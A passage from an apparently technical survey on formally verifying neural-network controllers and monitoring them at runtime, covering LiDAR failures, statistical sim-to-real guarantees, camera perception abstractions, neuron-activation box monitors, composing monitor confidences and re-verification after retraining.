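When the surfaces were covered, the two groups were safe in 91% and 90% of runs. These counts don't support Ivanov and colleagues' conclusion that verification is strongly correlated with safe behaviour in that setting, but they do suggest that the model was fairly accurate there. An unfinished proof is also weak evidence against a controller.

Reflections caused most of the additional crashes in the unmodified corridor. When a shiny surface deflects a ray, the LiDAR measures open space where there is a wall. The model excludes such reflections. Of the seven proved controllers, two were safe in only 2 of 20 runs in this corridor, while the other five were safe in 45 of 50. The training algorithm was a better predictor of safety than the proof. The six controllers trained with TD3 were safe in 54 of 60 runs, and the six trained with the older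 DDPG algorithm were safe in 22 of 60.

The researchers reproduced the failures in simulation by removing five rays around the turn. The four controllers they plotted were then safe in 24% to 83% of runs. The researchers could not train a network that reliably handled the missing rays.

### Later tests on hardware

Two studies by one research group in 2026 used statistical guarantees instead of proofs and reported successful transfer to real hardware. In *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*, Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026) train a network in simulation and test it on newly sampled scenarios, each consisting of a starting state and a sequence of disturbances. They add any scenario that ends in a violation to the training set and train again. If enough scenarios pass, they enlarge the region of starting states and repeat. For example,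 459 scenarios without a violation show with 99% confidence that at most 1% of such scenarios fail.

Curcio and colleagues tested their controllers on a real cart that balances a pole and on a real quadrotor. The final verified regions were 6 and 224 times as large as those a conventional mathematical method could certify. They also compared controllers from the first round of training, which had passed the statistical test for a smaller region, with those from the last round, and found that the larger region was essential for successful deployment. This may be because a controller that can recover from more starting states can also recover from more of the disturbances that the simulator leaves out.

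*Micro Neural Policies for Safe Real-Time Robotic Control* (Cao, Curcio and colleagues, 2026) used the same method for networks with two hidden layers of only 2 to 32 neurons. These also worked on both machines without retraining. The simulated noise was 5% for sensors and 1% for motors, drawn independently at each step, whereas several of the racing car's LiDAR rays failed together around the same corner. A statistical guarantee covers only scenarios like the sampled ones. Conformal prediction has the same limitation under distribution shift.

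### Cameras

Verification is harder when the controller relies on a camera, because nobody has an exact formula for the image. The image depends on the vehicle's position, lighting, weather, road surface and many other factors. One solution is to leave the camera out of the proof and state the conditions its output must satisfy.

Suppose a perception network uses an image to estimate the vehicle's distance from the wall. The true distance is p, the estimate is z, and the controller sets the speed to N(z). The vehicle is safe for the next second if N(z) ≤ p. Since N(z) is at most z/2, this holds whenever the estimate is at most twice the true distance. The proof doesn't require a model of the camera, but the permitted overestimate shrinks as the vehicle nears the wall. At 5 centimetres, the estimate may be at most 5 centimetres too high.

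Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues (2021), in *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception*, automate this reasoning. For each true state they compute a set of permitted estimates, which serves as an abstraction of the camera and perception network together:

1. Divide the state space into cells. In each cell, fit a linear function to the network's estimates, to account for systematic bias.
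2. Find the largest ball around the fitted value such that the controller preserves the safety invariant for every estimate in the ball.
3. Use a software verifier to check the controller and plant with these balls in place of the camera.
4. Run the perception network on new images and count how many estimates fall inside the balls.

The proof in step 3 applies to the real system only if every estimate is inside its ball, but step 4 just measures how often this is true. In a simulated lane-keeping car, more than 90% of the estimates were inside in some cells. The share of estimates inside was higher with smaller cells and less varied roads. It was low near the centre of the lane because the invariant required the car's tracking error never to grow, which leaves almost no room for a wrong estimate when that error is close to zero.

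Hsieh and colleagues consider this a minor problem, since a car in that region is already centred and pointing the right way. It would be more serious for the vehicle approaching a wall, because the region with the smallest permitted errors is also the most dangerous. They also warn against treating the 90% as a probability of safety, because the test images may not be distributed like those on real roads.

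A condition on the estimates can also serve as a monitor. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, demonstrate this on an aircraft that uses a camera to stay on a taxiway. They model the controller and the aircraft with finitely many states and first check that the system is safe with perfect perception. They then compute the *weakest assumption*, a condition that a perception network satisfies if and only if the modelled system is safe with that network.

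Such an assumption is hard to check at run time because it usually refers to the true state, which the aircraft uses the camera to estimate. If no other sensor measures that state, the monitor can check only the estimates, and it may accept only sequences that are safe for every possible true state. This is very restrictive. The vehicle may have started only 1 metre from the wall, so the monitor can allow at most 1 metre of travel in total. If the vehicle starts at 3 metres and the camera estimates this correctly, the network sets a speed of 1.25 and the monitor rejects the correct estimate. Păsăreanu and colleagues therefore also estimate how often a given perception network would trigger the monitor.

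### Watching the neurons

Another kind of monitor looks inside the network for signs that an input differs from the training data. Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019), in *Outside the Box*, built one for image classifiers:

1. Run the network on the training images and record the neuron values in one or more layers near the output.
2. For each class, group similar values and put the smallest possible box around each group.
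3. During operation, accept the network's answer only if the new neuron values lie in one of the boxes for that class.

The monitor's boxes are the same kind of set as in interval analysis, but they contain the values that occurred in training, whereas a verifier's box contains every value that can occur for a set of inputs. The abstraction is therefore sound for the training data, and the monitor never rejects an input that the developers used to build it. But Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling point out that an unfamiliar kind of input can also produce values inside a box. Acceptance therefore doesn't prove that the answer is correct or the action safe.

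In the vehicle's network, training distances from 1 to 3 metres give outputs in [1, 3] and [0, 1] for the two ReLUs. A distance of 3.2 metres gives 3.2 and 1.2, so the monitor flags it. Interval analysis proves that any values within the two intervals lead to a speed between 0.25 and 1.5. Every accepted input therefore produces a speed within those limits, but that speed may not suit the true distance. The monitor also can't detect the fault that makes the vehicle travel too far. It would flag the distance of 0.25 metres only because the training data contained no distances below 1 metre.

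*Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes* (Wu, Falcone and Bensalem, 2021) gives a small example of why grouping the values matters. Four correctly classified inputs produce pairs of neuron values, two near (0.15, 0.1) and two near (0.74, 0.66). Two misclassified inputs produce pairs near (0.34, 0.33). A single box around the four correct pairs also contains both misclassified ones, but two separate boxes exclude them. Wu and colleagues also put boxes around the misclassified values, and their monitor returns "uncertain" if a new value lies in both kinds of box.

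One experiment tested box-based monitors on a network that recognises handwritten digits, using 10,000 digits and 10,000 pictures of clothing. The monitors raised very few false alarms about digits that the network had classified correctly, but they accepted many of the clothing pictures. Smaller boxes caught more of the clothing. In the digit experiment of Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling, with five known and five unknown digits, enlarging the boxes by 9% was enough to eliminate false alarms, but larger boxes also let more unknown digits through. Each check took less than a millisecond.

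Slight changes to familiar inputs can also cause false alarms. In *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns*, Cheng computes sound bounds on the neuron values for all small changes to each training input and builds the monitor from those bounds. The monitor provably accepts every input within a chosen distance of a training input, which prevents some false alarms but doesn't prove that the network handles those inputs correctly. Box monitors give only a yes-or-no answer and can't adapt, so *Into the Unknown* (2020) instead measures how far a new input is from the familiar ones.

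### Combining monitors of several assumptions

A proof usually has several assumptions, each of which may need its own monitor. *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2021) combines such monitors into one estimate of whether the proof still applies. Each monitor gives a probability that its assumption holds, for example that the run started in the verified region or that recent readings fit the plant model. The method adjusts these probabilities using recorded data, so that an assumption with a confidence of 0.8 holds about 80% of the time.

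If the proof needs both assumptions, the simplest way to combine their probabilities is to multiply them. Confidences of 0.9 and 0.8 give 0.72, which is exact if the assumptions fail independently. Otherwise the true probability that both hold can be anywhere from 0.7 to 0.8. Averaging is less suitable because if one assumption certainly holds and the other certainly fails, an equal-weight average is 0.5, although the proof no longer applies.

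The proof guarantees that the system is safe whenever the assumptions hold, so the probability of safety is at least the probability that they hold. If the monitor's combined estimate doesn't overestimate the probability that the assumptions hold, it doesn't overestimate the probability of safety either. A low estimate doesn't mean that a crash is likely, though, unless safety depends on the assumptions.

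Ruchkin and colleagues tested this on two systems with neural network controllers, a car that has to climb a hill and an underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline. The table shows how well each confidence value separated runs that ended safely from those that didn't, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect:

| Source of the confidence | Car | Underwater vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker single monitor | 0.67 | 0.66 |
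| Better single monitor | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Weighted average | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| Product | 0.78 | 0.82 |

The product was the best of these, but it was still sometimes too high. In both systems, when Ruchkin and colleagues grouped its values into ten bands, the confidence in the worst band was about 18 percentage points higher than the actual share of safe outcomes. The combined confidence can therefore help decide when to switch to a fallback controller, but it does not guarantee safety.

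### After retraining

If a monitor finds inputs outside the expected range, developers may widen the range or retrain the network. Either change invalidates the old proof, but some of the work behind it may still be usable. *Continuous Safety Verification of Neural Networks* (Cheng and Yan, 2020) reuses the sets that the verifier computed for each layer.

If only the input range has grown, we only need to show that the new inputs still lead into one of the old sets, because the old proof covers the rest of the network. In one example, the old proof allowed a neuron in the second layer to reach 12. With a wider input range, interval analysis gives an upper bound of 12.4, which is too high. An exact analysis of just the first two layers shows that the neuron can't exceed 6.2, so the old proof still applies.

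If the weights have changed, the verifier can check separately that each layer still maps its old input set into its old output set. Suppose the vehicle must never exceed 1.6 metres per second, and retraining changes the network's first output weight from 0.5 to 0.52. The ReLU outputs still lie in [1, 3] and [0, 1], so the verifier only has to recompute the final sum. The highest possible speed is now 0.52·3 = 1.56 metres per second, so the property still holds.

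Cheng and Yan tried this on a small camera-guided vehicle whose network had been fine-tuned four times. Checking a wider input range took between 0.16% and 5.27% of the original verification time. Checking a retrained network took between 4.19% and 37.52%, if the separate checks all ran in parallel. The proofs covered only the layers after the image-processing part, and neuron values recorded on the track set the input range. If the sets from the old proof no longer fit from the first layer onwards, the verifier may have to start again.

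The purely statistical guarantees in the hardware studies have no layer-by-layer sets to reuse. Cao and colleagues note that compressing a network after such a test voids its guarantee, even if only to fit it on a smaller chip, so they trained small networks from the start. These needed 0.5 to 7.5 kilobytes of memory. A neuron monitor also needs new boxes after retraining, because the same input may produce different neuron values.
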